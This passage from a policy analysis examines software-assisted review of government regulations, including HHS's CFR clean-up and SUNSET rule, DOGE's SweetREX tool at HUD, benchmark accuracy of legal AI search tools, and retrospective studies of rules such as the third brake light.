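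By Sharkey's count, the rule corrected nearly 100 citations, about a third of the dead references that HHS had reported. HHS described the rule as covering only "a portion of the results", yet in 2022 it wrote that the clean-up had successfully dealt with the broken links. Sharkey and HHS may have counted in different units, since one amendment can replace a reference in several places, so it isn't clear how many dead references remained.

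### Two corrections and a new mistake

The rule at 42 CFR 412.42 limits what hospitals may charge Medicare patients. It cited three paragraphs of section 405.310, on services that Medicare does not cover. HHS says it moved that text to section 411.15 in the early 1980s, but the citation stayed the same for more than thirty years, so readers had to find the new location themselves. Software can detect that section 405.310 is missing, but someone then has to find out where the text went. In this case the paragraph letters had not changed, so HHS simply replaced 405.310(g), (k) and (m) with 411.15(g), (k) and (m).

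Correcting references to section 413.86, on Medicare payments toward the training of doctors, took more thought. The section had grown so long that in August 2004 HHS split it into nine sections, numbered 413.75 to 413.83. The department missed some references to the old section, and five months later it published a new rule that cited the old number. A program can detect that section 413.86 no longer exists, but there are nine possible replacements. HHS changed one reference to 413.76, which covers the calculation of payments, another to 413.75(b), and a third to 413.76 through 413.83. To choose correctly, someone had to read each citing rule and work out which part of the old section it referred to.

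The clean-up rule also contains its own errors. One entry is meant to correct a wrong reference in section 422.1094, part of the rules for Medicare Advantage, the private alternative to standard Medicare. In the preamble, the explanatory text at the front of the rule, HHS gives the correct replacement as section 422.1088. But the instruction that changes the CFR inserts section 423.1088, which belongs to the separate rules for Medicare's drug benefit. The preamble entry also gives the old reference as 422.858 in one sentence and 423.858 in another. HHS was correcting a parallel section of the drug rules at the same time, so somebody probably mixed up the two.

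A scan for broken references would miss this mistake because section 423.1088 exists. Only a reader who knows which program the rule concerns would notice that the reference is to the wrong section. Another mistake is harmless because it appears only in the preamble. In explaining a change to 45 CFR 75.372, HHS wrote that sections 75.382 through 75.485 were empty, but that range includes section 75.386, which it was telling readers to consult. HHS presumably meant 75.382 through 75.385.

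People probably made these errors, since HHS described using the software to find faults but not to draft the corrections. They are the same sort of clerical mistake that the rule was meant to fix. One reference that the rule corrected was right in the 2008 edition of the CFR, but HHS mistyped it in 2009 while amending the paragraph. An agency that uses such a tool would benefit from running it again on its own corrections and having someone read the references it doesn't flag.

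### Why an unedited rule may still be a good one

HHS gave much more weight to the finding that 85 percent of its pre-1990 regulations had not been edited. It took this as a sign that a full human review would find many rules that needed changing, and added that older rules are generally more likely to be obsolete.

The American Action Forum's *Comments to HHS on Securing Updated and Necessary Statutory Evaluations Timely* (2021) argue, with some justification, that a rule from the 1980s or 1990s that still works as intended is probably out of date, because regulators could not have foreseen later technology. Requirements for paper copies are a good example. In 2019 the FDA stopped asking companies for multiple copies of their medical device applications and began to accept a single electronic file.

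But the date of the last edit shows only when the text last changed, and an agency may have reviewed the rule several times since then and kept it. HHS made this point in 2022, adding that many rules that set standards for industry have stayed the same because they work. Its examples were the rules on food labeling, color additives and what a food must contain, which companies rely on when they design products. The White House budget office had told agencies in 2011 not to question longstanding rules "simply because they are longstanding".

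Recently edited rules can contain errors too. Many of the wrong references in the clean-up rule came from amendments that HHS made between 2004 and 2016. In 2016, for example, the department renumbered a group of rules on aging and disability programs without updating the references inside them. The scan would have treated those sections as up to date.

North Carolina gives a rough idea of what happens when a state reviews all its rules. HHS cites a local policy organization's figures on 19,361 rules that the state had put through its review. The state renewed 61 percent of them without change, sent about 29 percent back through rulemaking, presumably for an update, and dropped about 10 percent. The renewals were automatic, so some of the renewed rules may have had little scrutiny.

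HHS could have checked its own rules in the same way on a small scale. It drew a random sample of ten rulemakings for its cost estimates and looked up whether each had a large economic effect or affected many small organizations, but it did not report whether any were out of date. Asking specialists that question about a few hundred sections, some unedited and some recently amended, would have shown whether the 85 percent figure was evidence of outdated rules.

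Broughel objected that HHS had no evidence for its later claim that old rules "work as intended". He was right, but the department's critics had not shown that the rules were failing either, and a rule's age alone can't show whether it works.

HHS made a similar leap about complexity. It cited Mercatus data on Shannon entropy, a measure of how much information a text contains, as a sign that its rules were too complicated. Its regulations scored 8.2, while a typical Shakespeare play scores 8.0. In 2022 HHS replied that rules about medicine and engineering contain a lot of information, and that companies often ask the FDA to add examples to a rule because the examples make it clearer.

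### The SUNSET rule

HHS used the scan to support a rule that would have changed the default for nearly all the regulations it had issued. It proposed the rule, *Securing Updated and Necessary Statutory Evaluations Timely* (SUNSET), in November 2020 and issued it on January 19, 2021, the day before Joe Biden took office.

Under the SUNSET rule, HHS would first assess whether each existing rule significantly affected many small organizations. If it did, the department would fully review the rule using the Section 610 criteria. A rule would expire if HHS did not complete these steps within ten years of issuing or last assessing it, though no rule could expire until five years after the year SUNSET took effect. For most older rules, the first deadline was the end of 2026. The department could postpone a rule's expiry once, by up to a year.

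HHS argued that forty years of orders and statutes had failed because agencies faced no consequences for ignoring them, and that staff would have a strong reason to review rules if unreviewed rules lapsed. The 85 percent figure supported the first claim because it was evidence that HHS had neglected its rules. But the scan had not identified which rules fell under Section 610, and HHS conceded that AI could not yet easily judge whether a rule met that section's criteria.

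The department also used AI to list its rules and their dates so that the public could work out when each would expire. It believed the list was accurate but acknowledged that some rules might be missing. This was a new risk, because people using the list would have had no warning that a missing rule was due to expire.

Almost all of the more than 500 comments on the proposal opposed it. Opponents included medical organizations, state attorneys general, tribal governments and large industry associations. Santa Clara County in California and several other plaintiffs sued in March 2021. HHS postponed the start date twice and withdrew the rule in May 2022, before it took effect.

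HHS withdrew the SUNSET rule partly because of its cost. In 2021 it estimated that the rule would cost $60.2 million to $177.2 million over ten years, or $8.6 million to $25.2 million a year, at a 7 percent discount rate. Most of this was the time the public would spend writing comments. In 2022 it estimated that withdrawing the rule would save $75.5 million a year at the same discount rate, about three times the top of the earlier annual range, or $69.9 million a year at a 3 percent rate.

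The first analysis put each assessment at 3 to 10 hours, and the second at 40 to 100. Each estimate suited the administration that produced it, but the second is easier to believe because staff would have had to publish a notice, open a public docket, gather data, consider the comments and publish the full results for every assessment. HHS also disclosed in 2022 that an outside economist had drafted the first analysis and that, as far as it knew, none of its own economists had worked on it.

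The other main reason was legal. An agency that repeals a rule has to explain why, taking into account the facts behind the rule and the people who rely on it. The SUNSET rule set expiry dates on thousands of different rules for a single reason, the value of regular reviews, and HHS concluded that this was unlawful. HHS also noted that Congress had written an automatic lapse into another section of the Regulatory Flexibility Act but not into Section 610.

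Supporters of the SUNSET rule replied that HHS could keep any rule from expiring by reviewing it on time. The American Action Forum thought it odd for a department to call a legal duty too burdensome when it would not accept that excuse from a company. That is a fair complaint about Section 610, but SUNSET also required HHS to assess thousands of rules that Section 610 does not cover. The group suggested limiting the reviews to rules that HHS had already identified as affecting small organizations, and Broughel suggested starting with a single agency. HHS also rejected these narrower versions because it did not want a binding schedule to take staff away from emergencies such as the COVID-19 pandemic. A pilot in one agency would at least have shown how many old rules needed changing, which the scan could not show.

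### Clean-up and harder judgments

Ohio, which used RegExplorer on its administrative code, had a clear success when it repealed rules for lottery games that nobody plays any more. The state runs the lottery, so it knows which games have ended, and hardly anyone can need a discontinued game's rules once the time for claiming prizes has passed. Officials can therefore identify these rules as outdated by checking whether the game is over and the claim period has passed, however recently someone edited the text.

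Other rules contain an outdated phrase but still do something important. Until the clean-up, regulations for three federal health programs referred to poverty guidelines from the Community Services Administration, an agency that no longer exists. The National Health Service Corps rule, for instance, used those guidelines to decide which patients should pay nothing or only a nominal charge. HHS replaced the reference with its own current guidelines and kept the protection for poor patients. A tool that searched for the names of defunct agencies would correctly flag this rule, but deleting the rule because of the flag would harm those patients.

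In Recommendation 2023-3, ACUS endorsed software for finding typing errors, wrong cross-references, overlaps, and rules that are redundant or outmoded, and advised officials to assess the output carefully before relying on it. It did not address using software for the harder task of deciding which rules an agency should modify, strengthen or eliminate to serve a statute's goals or reduce burdens, because the risks and benefits were "still unclear". This division is sensible, but identifying outmoded rules is closer to the harder task. A program can find signs that a rule is outmoded, such as a requirement for triplicate copies, but someone who knows the subject has to confirm it.

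Being able to read every section is a real gain, because hardly anyone would have nominated 42 CFR 412.42 for review. The mistake of treating age as a sign of neglect predates the software. Section 610 already told agencies to consider the time since a rule's last evaluation, but alongside complaints, complexity and changes in technology, and agencies applied these factors to only a few rules. HHS treated the date of the last edit, which a computer can look up, as a sign of neglect. Partly on that basis, it would have set a deadline for most of the roughly 12,400 regulations more than ten years old.

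## Deciding whether a law requires the rule

Whether an agency is free to drop a rule depends on the statute, not on the rule's age or on a dead citation in it. In the spreadsheet from SweetREX, DOGE's tool at the housing department (HUD), the first column that staff have to answer is a yes-or-no column headed "Statutorily Required". A no means that the software recommends deleting the whole section.

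DOGE told staff that the aim was to remove provisions that might be overreach or that imposed unnecessary burdens "beyond what Congress has legislated". This test is easy to confuse with asking whether a rule is lawful or whether it is useful.

### Required, lawful and useful

Congress often writes that an agency "may" issue rules on a subject. Rules within that power are lawful, but the statute doesn't require them. When Congress writes "shall", the agency has to issue a rule but usually chooses the details. The Clean Air Act, for example, requires air quality limits but leaves the numbers to the EPA, a distinction that is hard to record in a yes-or-no column.

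HUD's ethics rules, which DOGE used as an example, show the difference between a rule that a law allows and one that it requires. They bar HUD employees from taking federal rent subsidies for tenants in property they own, with a few exceptions, such as a house they inherit with the tenant already living there. This stops officials from profiting from programs they run. Under one of the laws HUD cites for these rules, the president "may" issue regulations on the conduct of federal employees, so that law allows the rules but does not require them. HUD also cites two executive orders and the government-wide ethics regulations. DOGE wrote that the software collects statutory text from the US Code website, which would leave these out.

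The model may not have separated the two questions either. In one sample row in the reviewers' guide, the answer seems to be yes, but the explanation cites a farm statute "authorizing" a measure, a word that suggests permission rather than a requirement.

A legal requirement can also be useless. *What Is the Law?* (Surani, Gailmard and colleagues, 2025) describes a statute that makes the Federal Reserve report every year on obstacles to the circulation of $1 coins. The government suspended production of the coins for circulation in 2012, and the Federal Reserve has recommended ending the report ever since. SweetREX would classify a regulation with that sort of backing as required by law.

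The reverse case, a useful rule that no statute requires, is probably much more common. Before Virginia had AI tools, its agencies separated requirements dictated by statute from "discretionary" ones. In a 2024 review reproduced by the Virginia Office of Regulatory Management, the state's housing department counted 161,262 discretionary requirements in its building and fire regulations, almost half the state's total. It judged 98.5 percent of them critical to public health, safety and welfare. The department had a reason to overstate that share, because critical requirements were exempt from the governor's cuts. Even if it exaggerated considerably, testing only whether a statute required each rule would have marked many safety rules for deletion.

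Some supporters of deregulation would accept that result because they think agencies should do only what legislators command, and that legislators can vote for any safety rule that matters. But Congress chose the word "may" in many statutes because it wanted an agency with technical staff to decide. Deleting every optional rule would overrule Congress as well as the agency.

### What *Loper Bright* changed

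DOGE based its instructions partly on *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, which the Supreme Court decided in June 2024. Under a 1984 precedent, *Chevron*, a court that found a statute unclear had to accept the agency's reading if it was permissible, even if the judges would have read the statute differently. *Loper Bright* concerned a rule that made some herring boats pay for the observers the government placed on them. The fisheries law allowed the observers but did not mention payment for those boats. The Court overruled *Chevron* and sent the herring boat dispute back to the lower courts. Judges must now "exercise their independent judgment" (quoted in FedScoop) and look for the best reading of the statute.

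An agency's view can still persuade a judge. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) lists the factors from *Skidmore*, an older case: how thoroughly the agency considered the statute, whether its reasoning is valid, whether its reading has stayed consistent, and anything else that makes the view persuasive. Much of the evidence on these factors is in agency files and earlier decisions, which DOGE does not list among the model's inputs.

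Under the Court's ruling, judges still respect an agency's discretion where the best reading of a statute is that Congress granted it, and they check that the agency stayed within its limits and gave good reasons. The Court also did not reopen earlier cases in which judges had upheld particular rules under *Chevron*. A model given only a rule and its statute could therefore flag a rule that a court has already approved.

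*Loper Bright* is about whether an agency had the authority to issue a rule. It does not support deleting a rule because Congress allowed it but did not require it. The decision also applies to deregulation. If an agency repeals a rule based on a new, narrower reading of the statute, courts do not defer to that reading.

### The nine criteria

The reviewers' guide lists nine criteria, which DOGE says it derived from *Loper Bright* and Executive Order 14219. The first seven match the order's seven classes of rule, but the last two, on redundancy and race, appear in neither source. None of the nine concerns whether a statute requires the rule. They seem instead to determine which clauses the software marks for removal within a section that staff keep, since the spreadsheet labels those clauses "Non Compliant".

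| Criterion, shortened | Kind of question | What a reviewer needs besides the rule's text |
|---|---|---|
| 1. No clear basis in the best reading of the statute | Law | All the relevant statutes and the court decisions on them |
| 2. Serious constitutional concerns | Law | Court decisions, and how the agency applies the rule |
| 3. Unlawful delegation of legislative power | Law | The statute and court decisions |
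| 4. Major issue without clear authorization | Law | The statute, and the size of the rule's effects |
| 5. Costs to private parties appear to outweigh public benefits | Cost | Data on costs and benefits |
| 6. Unjustified harm to national interests such as innovation | Policy | Evidence of harm, and a view on which interests matter most |
| 7. Undue burden on small or private businesses | Cost | Who has to comply, and what it costs them |
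| 8. Repeats the statute without adding anything | Policy, on drafting | The statute |
| 9. Classifies people explicitly by race | Law | Nothing to find it; court decisions to judge it |

Only the ninth criterion can be applied from the rule's text alone, and the answer does little to settle whether the rule is lawful. HUD runs housing programs for Native American tribes, and since 1974 the Supreme Court has treated tribal membership as a political status rather than a racial one. A model that missed this distinction would flag lawful rules. The eighth criterion requires only comparing the rule with the statute, a task that suits a language model.

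Criteria five to seven require facts that are in neither text. For example, a section that requires a landlord to keep a record doesn't show how many landlords there are or how long the record takes to keep. DOGE concedes the problem by describing these three criteria as "high-level" policy considerations or judgments. In its slides, it promised a "basic economic impact" for each rule, with a more complex version about a month later.

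The legal criteria are harder to apply than they look. When DOGE wrote them, the Supreme Court had not struck down a federal statute for unlawful delegation since the 1930s, so a model that applied the third criterion as courts do would almost never flag anything. A former Labor Department employee told FedScoop that *Loper Bright* only "vaguely articulates" the ways Congress can delegate authority, and thought it "infeasible" for a language model to make reasoned judgments about them. That probably underrates the models, which can write a competent argument on either side. But courts are still working out the answers, so there is often no settled result to check the model's conclusion against.

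### Missing citations

Even a tool that reads statutes perfectly will misjudge whether a law requires a rule if it doesn't have the right statute. Virginia's incomplete citations create this risk. For example, a Medicaid rule may exist because the federal government makes it a condition of funding, yet cite only a general state statute. A tool that compared the rule with that statute would wrongly classify it as the state's choice.

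A tool that searches all of state and federal law may miss the one provision that matters among millions of words, or find it but fail to identify it as applicable. The Virginia Office of Regulatory Management considers such searches prone to false positives.

SweetREX, which also relies on an agency's own citations, has a similar gap at HUD, because Congress makes some housing policy in annual spending laws. For example, Congress created HUD's Rental Assistance Demonstration, which converts public housing to a different kind of subsidy, in the spending law for 2012. A rule based on such a provision could easily look optional.

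### Why the share of unneeded rules matters

The harm from wrong flags depends partly on how many rules are unneeded. Suppose a hypothetical tool catches 90 percent of the unneeded sections in a code and wrongly flags 15 percent of the needed ones. If an agency runs it on 1,000 sections, of which 300 are unneeded, the tool flags 270 of those and 105 of the 700 needed sections. Of these 375 flags, 28 percent are wrong.

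If only 100 of the sections are unneeded, the same tool flags 90 of them and 135 of the 900 needed ones, so 60 percent of its flags are wrong.

| Unneeded sections in 1,000 | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Total flags | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 450 | 75 | 525 | 14% |
| 300 | 270 | 105 | 375 | 28% |
| 100 | 90 | 135 | 225 | 60% |

At these error rates, most flags are wrong when fewer than about one section in seven is not required by statute. DOGE's plan to eliminate half of all federal regulations assumed a share close to the one in the top row. North Carolina dropped about 10 percent of its rules after its review, which is closer to the bottom row, but the state was checking whether the rules were still needed, not whether a statute required them.

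An agency can also change the error rates by instructing the model to be stricter or more lenient. A stricter model catches more unneeded sections but also wrongly flags more needed ones. The slide that HUD withheld presumably shows this setting for SweetREX.

### Measured error rates

Nobody seems to have published an error rate for deciding whether a rule is statutorily required. The nearest evidence comes from Stanford's Regulation, Evaluation, and Governance Lab (RegLab), which builds and tests software for finding provisions in legal codes. Surani and colleagues tested the lab's own tool, the Statutory Research Assistant (STARA). In *AI for Statutory Simplification*, Hariri and Ho (2025) turned a Labor Department survey of state unemployment insurance laws into a test called LaborBench, explicitly with Ohio's and DOGE's ambitions in mind. In *Benchmarking Legal RAG*, Afane, Hariri and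 colleagues (2026) then ran STARA and two commercial products on 1,647 of LaborBench's yes-or-no questions.

The table includes precision, the share of a tool's findings that are correct, and recall, the share of the real provisions that the tool finds.

| Study | Task | System | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surani and colleagues | Reports that Congress requires | STARA | Precision 96%, recall 99.5% |
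| Surani and colleagues | Federal crimes | STARA | Precision 98%, recall 99.8% |
| Surani and colleagues | Federal crimes | Westlaw's AI survey tool | Precision at most 41.5%, recall 7.2% |
| Surani and colleagues | San Francisco commissions | STARA | Precision 94%, recall 100% |
| Hariri and Ho | State unemployment laws | Best of five general models | Accuracy 68% |
| Afane and colleagues | State unemployment laws | Westlaw AI | Accuracy 58% |
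| Afane and colleagues | State unemployment laws | Lexis+ AI | Accuracy 64% |
| Afane and colleagues | State unemployment laws | STARA | Accuracy 83%, or 92% after corrections |

STARA splits a legal code into small provisions and attaches the context a lawyer would look up: the headings above a provision, the definitions of its terms, and the opening words of any list it belongs to. A language model turns the user's question into a detailed checklist. The software uses keywords to narrow the code to a few thousand provisions, and the model checks each one against the checklist.

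San Francisco was a good practical test for the lab because nobody knew how many commissions and advisory bodies the city had. STARA searched the municipal code and almost 16,000 resolutions in 20 minutes, at a computing cost of about 86 cents. It found all 111 commissions the city already knew of and 33 more. Two city employees who searched part of the code by hand for about two hours found 60 and 86 percent of the known bodies in that part. The precision figures are less certain than the recall figures because each comes from a sample of only 50 finds. With three errors in 50, the true precision could plausibly be as low as about 84 percent.

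The lab also removed parts of STARA to see which ones mattered. When the model received only the raw text of a provision and basic instructions, its precision on federal crimes was 58 percent. Better instructions raised this to 76 percent, and adding the surrounding text raised it to 96 percent. Recall stayed above 98 percent, so the model rarely overlooked a crime, but it often mistook a civil penalty for one, and context helped it tell them apart. SweetREX's model would need the same skill to distinguish a statute that requires a rule from one that only mentions the rule's subject. DOGE's slide on inputs describes how the software attaches statutes to each section, but it doesn't mention adding definitions from elsewhere in the regulations.

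LaborBench was harder. A team of Labor Department lawyers spends about six months comparing the states' unemployment laws, and Hariri and Ho used the resulting tables as the answer key. The distinctions can be fine. Colorado and the federal government define an employer in nearly the same words, as someone who employed at least one person on 20 days, each in a different week, but Google's Gemini model wrongly gave Colorado's threshold as 20 days and the federal one as 20 weeks. The five models tested on LaborBench were small or older ones, and the best models of late 2026 would surely do better than 68 percent. The commercial products that Afane and colleagues tested did even worse, so specialized legal tools aren't necessarily more accurate than general ones.

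Several of the errors that Afane and colleagues examined concerned legal authority, the subject of DOGE's first criterion. One question was whether a state may deduct food stamp debts from a person's unemployment benefits. Michigan has a statute that lets its unemployment agency share information with the federal department that runs the food stamp program, and STARA mistook this for permission to deduct money. Westlaw's tool produced 21 apparent false positives on the same question, only one of which was correct, and it often relied on laws about deducting child support.

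For a tool like SweetREX, missed provisions are the most serious errors. If the software misses a statute that requires a rule, the answer in the first column becomes no and the rule goes on the deletion list. After corrections, STARA missed about 11 percent of the provisions that existed in the LaborBench test, close to the 15 percent in the illustration above. Lexis+ AI missed 71 percent by the original answer key. Two questions accounted for about a third of STARA's misses, largely because states worded the provisions in ways the keyword filter did not catch. In some states the rule was in a regulation or policy document, but STARA searched only statutes.

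RegLab built both STARA and the benchmark, so outside tests would be welcome. The corrected figure of 92 percent may also be a little high, because the researchers rechecked only the answers where STARA and the Labor Department disagreed. If both missed the same provision, the test would count that error as correct.

There is much less evidence about SweetREX itself. The Daily Beast reports that one HUD employee told the Washington Post that the tool had made several errors, and that in "a couple places" it had classified a rule's language as outside the statute. TechSpot's *DOGE's AI tool misreads law* repeats the account. A handful of errors in 1,083 decisions would be a low error rate if staff had checked every decision, but the employee did not say how many they checked. HUD's spokesperson responded that the department did not intend the tool to replace its staff's judgment and expertise.

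### San Francisco's mandated reports

San Francisco also used STARA to find legal requirements, but not to decide which ones to keep. *Cleaning Up Policy Sludge* (Surani, Gailmard and colleagues, 2025) describes how the software searched 16 million words and found 528 reports that the law required city departments to write. The city attorney's office then asked the departments which reports were obsolete or duplicated others. One, due every two years, covered newspaper racks, which have nearly disappeared from the streets. The city attorney proposed eliminating or merging 174 reports, about 36 percent of those the city could amend, according to the Daily Journal.

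Members of the city's Board of Supervisors still disagreed about which reports were useful. Supervisor Myrna Melgar thought most of the changes sensible but asked whether the city should stop checking that women are paid the same as men, Mission Local (2026) reported in June. The board passed the 362-page ordinance in July by seven votes to four. By then, amendments had restored several reports, including ones on domestic violence and sexual harassment, but the ordinance cut audits of the city's surveillance technology from every year to every five years. Shamann Walton, a supervisor who voted against it, said the reporting requirements "are in place for a reason" (Mission Local, 2026). In both accounts, supervisors argued about what the requirements were for, and nobody disputed that the software had identified them correctly. They could have that argument because the proposal did not treat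 a requirement's legal status as deciding whether to keep it.

### Checking a no

Earlier reviews rarely checked whether the law required each rule in an entire code. Clinton's 1995 review came close, since agencies had to separate the rules they could change on their own from those that needed a new statute. Virginia's hand count came closer still. But in both cases agency staff who knew the programs made the judgments, and the lack of a statutory requirement was not enough reason to delete a rule.

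Lawyers also misread and overlook statutes. In the LaborBench test, 135 of the 181 provisions that STARA seemed to have wrongly identified were real ones that the Labor Department's lawyers had missed. That weakness predates AI, but misreading legal authority on a mass scale is largely a new failure, because a reviewer working by hand could never get through enough rules to cause it. A model can also repeat the same mistake wherever similar wording appears. In one check by Afane and colleagues, Westlaw's tool answered yes to all 24 questions about workers whom states exclude from unemployment insurance, and seven of the answers were wrong.

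Defenders of the tools reply that nobody has to trust the model, because a reviewer can check each flag against the statute it cites. DOGE promised HUD "evidence-backed flags" that would protect the department in court, and SweetREX points to the most relevant passages for each section. In *STARA Datasets*, Stanford RegLab tells users to verify important information in the original statutes. This is a good reply when the tool cites something. The Stanford researchers could review all 181 of STARA's apparent false positives because each came with a citation.

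Human review is a weaker check on the answers that lead to deletion. When the tool's answer is that a law requires the rule, that answer rests on a particular passage, which a lawyer can read in a few minutes. No passage can confirm that no statute anywhere requires the rule. A reviewer can read the statutes the tool used and agree that none of them requires the rule, but both can still be wrong because the relevant law was not among them.

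A second search would catch some of these mistakes and could be affordable. STARA already covers the US Code and the CFR, according to Stanford RegLab's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The US Code is about twice as long as the San Francisco texts, so at the price of the commission search, searching the whole Code for one question would cost less than $2. By this very rough estimate, doing so for each of some 200,000 federal sections would cost less than $400,000, excluding the cost of reviewing the results. The search would still miss laws outside the Code. Virginia's suggestion that agencies complete their own citations deals with the problem more directly, because a reviewer with a full list of the statutes behind a rule could check a finding that no law requires it almost as easily as a finding that one does.

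## Measuring what a rule has done in practice

A reviewer who has established that no statute requires a rule still has to decide whether it is worth keeping. The best evidence is what the rule has done since it took effect, such as how many injuries it has prevented and what firms have spent to comply. Agencies have neglected measuring these effects, known as ex post evaluation, more than any other part of retrospective review.

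### What would have happened anyway

An evaluator has to estimate what would have happened without a rule (the counterfactual), not just compare conditions before and after it, because conditions also change for other reasons. A recession can reduce air pollution by closing factories, for example, and manufacturers may improve their products without being required to. Morgenstern (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of U.S. Federal Environmental Regulation*, considers estimating the counterfactual the hardest part of evaluating a rule.

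The usual solution is to find a similar comparison group that the rule did not cover. The economist Randall Lutter did this for an FDA rule on egg farms, which was meant to reduce infections from one type of Salmonella that people catch mostly from eggs. He compared these infections with those from other types, which share the same risk factors but are common in poultry and not in eggs. If both had fallen by 10 percent after the rule, for example, the rule would probably have achieved nothing, although a before-and-after count would make it look responsible for the whole decline. In the actual data, Lutter could not rule out that the rule had no effect, but he may have missed a small benefit because illness counts vary a good deal for other reasons.

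When there is no comparison group, evaluators may instead model the industry as it would have been under a different rule, or use the market price of pollution permits to measure compliance costs. Both methods add assumptions that others can dispute.

### The third brake light

Few rules have a better evaluation record than the one requiring a third brake light on American cars. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) issued it in 1983, and every new car since the 1986 model year has had a red lamp at the center of the rear, usually above the other two. The lamp should help following drivers notice braking sooner. NHTSA published an evaluation plan with the rule, although Reagan had dropped the requirement for such plans two years earlier.

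NHTSA had good reason to expect a large effect. In trials with taxis and telephone company cars, those with the lamp had about 35 percent fewer rear-end crashes than those without it. The agency rounded this down and forecast a 33 percent reduction.

Kahane and Hertz (1998), in *The Long-Term Effectiveness of Center High Mounted Stop Lamps*, measured the lamp's effect over ten years for the agency's evaluation division. They used police crash reports from eight states to compare 1986–89 models, which all had the lamp, with 1982–85 models, which mostly did not. For each group, they calculated the ratio of rear impacts to all other crashes. The lamp should not affect the other crashes, so the ratio allowed for differences in how much people drove the two groups of cars. They also adjusted for the cars' age and for owners who had added a lamp to an older car.

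| Period | Reduction in rear-end crashes | Margin of error, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast in 1983 | 33% | none given |
| 1986 | 5.1% | about 2.6 either way |
| 1987 | 8.5% | about 2.4 either way |
| 1988 | 7.2% | about 2.4 either way |
| 1989–95 | 4.3% | about 1.5 either way |

The effect faded after 1987 and then settled at about an eighth of the forecast, perhaps because drivers had become used to the lamps. The lamps cost $13.60 per vehicle, while NHTSA had forecast at most $10.37 in the same year's dollars. Even so, the rule was clearly worth keeping. Once every car and light truck had the lamp, it would prevent $655 million of property damage and 58,000 to 70,000 injuries a year, at an annual cost of about $206 million. It had little or no effect on deaths.

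NHTSA's first evaluation, from the summer of 1986, had put the reduction at 15 percent, and its second, from 1987 data, at 11.3 percent. Relying on a single early study would have misled the agency about the long-term figure, which it found only because it kept measuring.

### How good the forecasts were

For most rules nobody has done this work, so a reviewer who wants figures has to rely on the agency's original forecast, if it made one. Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson's *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (1999) compared predicted and actual costs for 25 environmental and workplace safety rules, and found that agencies had overestimated total costs for 12 of them and underestimated them for 6. According to *Do Regulators Overestimate the Costs of Regulation?*, a 2011 working paper, the most popular explanation for overestimates is that regulators fail to allow for the cheaper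 methods of compliance that firms will invent.

In 2006, Harrington extended the comparison to 61 rules. He concluded that costs and benefits both tended to be lower than predicted, and that predictions of the ratio between them were unbiased. The White House budget office, OMB, repeated this conclusion in its 2011 report to Congress, which made it sound as if evaluators had measured the benefits and costs of dozens of rules.

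Lutter (2013), in *Regulatory policy*, went back to the studies behind that statement and found only five rules for which anyone had measured both the costs and a reasonable proxy for the benefits, such as injuries avoided. All five came from NHTSA, including the one on the third brake light. For pesticide bans, the largest group of rules in the comparison, the researchers had used the cost per acre that farmers could no longer treat. The number of untreated acres does not show whether anyone's health improved. For vehicle emissions rules, they had costs but no measure of benefits.

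Resources for the Future, the research institute where Morgenstern works, then ran a larger project. The institute first planned to evaluate whole classes of environmental rules so that researchers could not pick the interesting ones, but the data were too poor. It used case studies instead, mostly chosen by competition, which covered 34 outcomes of 24 regulations. Morgenstern counted a forecast as accurate if it came within about 25 percent of the result.

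| Rules | Main basis for comparison | Forecast of costs | Forecast of benefits or effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trading of acid rain permits | Model of the same power plants under other rules | Too low | Too high |
| Renewable fuel standard | Price of biofuel credits | Too low | Not compared |
| Salmonella in eggs | Salmonella types not found in eggs | Not compared | Too high |
| Pulp and paper mills | Mills outside the rule | Not compared | 2 accurate, 3 too high |
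| Toxic releases from several industries | Unregulated plants in other industries | Not compared | 5 too high, 1 too low |
| Critical habitat for endangered species | Similar land without the designation | Too high | Not compared |
| Efficiency of five home appliances | The Energy Department's own forecasts | 5 too high | 5 too low |
| Wastewater loans in four states | Plants that asked for a loan and did not get one | 4 too high | 4 accurate |

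In total, agencies overestimated costs in ten cases, underestimated them in two and forecast them accurately in none. They overestimated benefits in ten cases, underestimated them in six and were accurate in six. Morgenstern sees a slight tendency to overestimate both, but warns that the cases are too few and too varied for statistical conclusions. The caution is justified because nine of the ten cost overestimates come from two studies, on appliances and wastewater loans.

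Agencies overestimated both what rules would cost and what they would achieve partly because they sometimes used old information about what firms were already doing. In at least one case, the EPA overlooked firms that had already cut their emissions under state rules or voluntary programs, so the federal rule cost less and achieved less than the agency forecast.

These errors often do not cancel out for individual rules, so a reviewer deciding about one rule learns little from the average error. The appliance standards turned out better than forecast on both costs and benefits, while acid rain trading turned out worse on both. In the renewable fuel case, the price of biofuel credits, which sets an upper limit on what the rule added to fuel prices, exceeded the EPA's cost estimate by as much as 1,400 percent in 2013.

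### Why agencies seldom measure

Lutter asked why NHTSA had finished 92 evaluations since 1973 while the EPA, whose rules have the highest costs and benefits of any executive agency, rarely evaluated individual rules. Differences in data explain much of this. Police routinely record crashes, and older cars without a new safety feature stay on the road for years, which gives NHTSA a comparison group. The EPA often has nothing similar. It has also issued several fuel and engine rules for the same pollutants at about the same time, and Harrington thought separating their effects afterwards would probably be impossible.

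The EPA also has less use for an evaluation that compares the costs and benefits of national air quality standards, because the law bars it from considering cost when it sets them. When it does look back, it tends to assess whole programs. Its 1997 study of the Clean Air Act estimated about $22 trillion in benefits over 20 years and $523 billion in costs, but gave no separate figures for individual rules. The result also depended on the doubtful assumption that, without the Act, the air in six American metropolitan areas would have become worse than Bombay's.

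Obama's orders of 2011 and 2012 asked agencies to measure the "actual results" of their rules. The EPA responded with a study of five cases that covered only costs. In its 2011 plan, it also claimed savings of $278 million to $300 million from reconsidering one of its proposals, on renovating homes with lead paint. Lutter points out that these savings had nothing to do with a retrospective review. The agency dropped the estimate from its next plan.

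Even NHTSA's 17 evaluations after 2005 seem to have measured either costs or effectiveness, never both, so a reader has to combine several reports to judge whether a rule was worthwhile.

Costs are also hard to measure, because firms treat them as confidential and a firm that dislikes a rule has a reason to exaggerate them. NHTSA gets around this by paying contractors to take vehicles apart, weigh the pieces and price each one. Most agencies would have to ask the firms, and the Paperwork Reduction Act makes that harder by requiring OMB's approval before an agency collects information from ten or more members of the public.

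Agencies can measure what a rule has done if they plan early. If they wait until the rule is ten years old, it may be too late to collect information about conditions before it. Miller's team at George Washington University read 22 important rules that agencies proposed in 2014 and found that none included a plan for later review (Miller 2015, *Learning from Experience: Retrospective Review of Regulations in 2014*).

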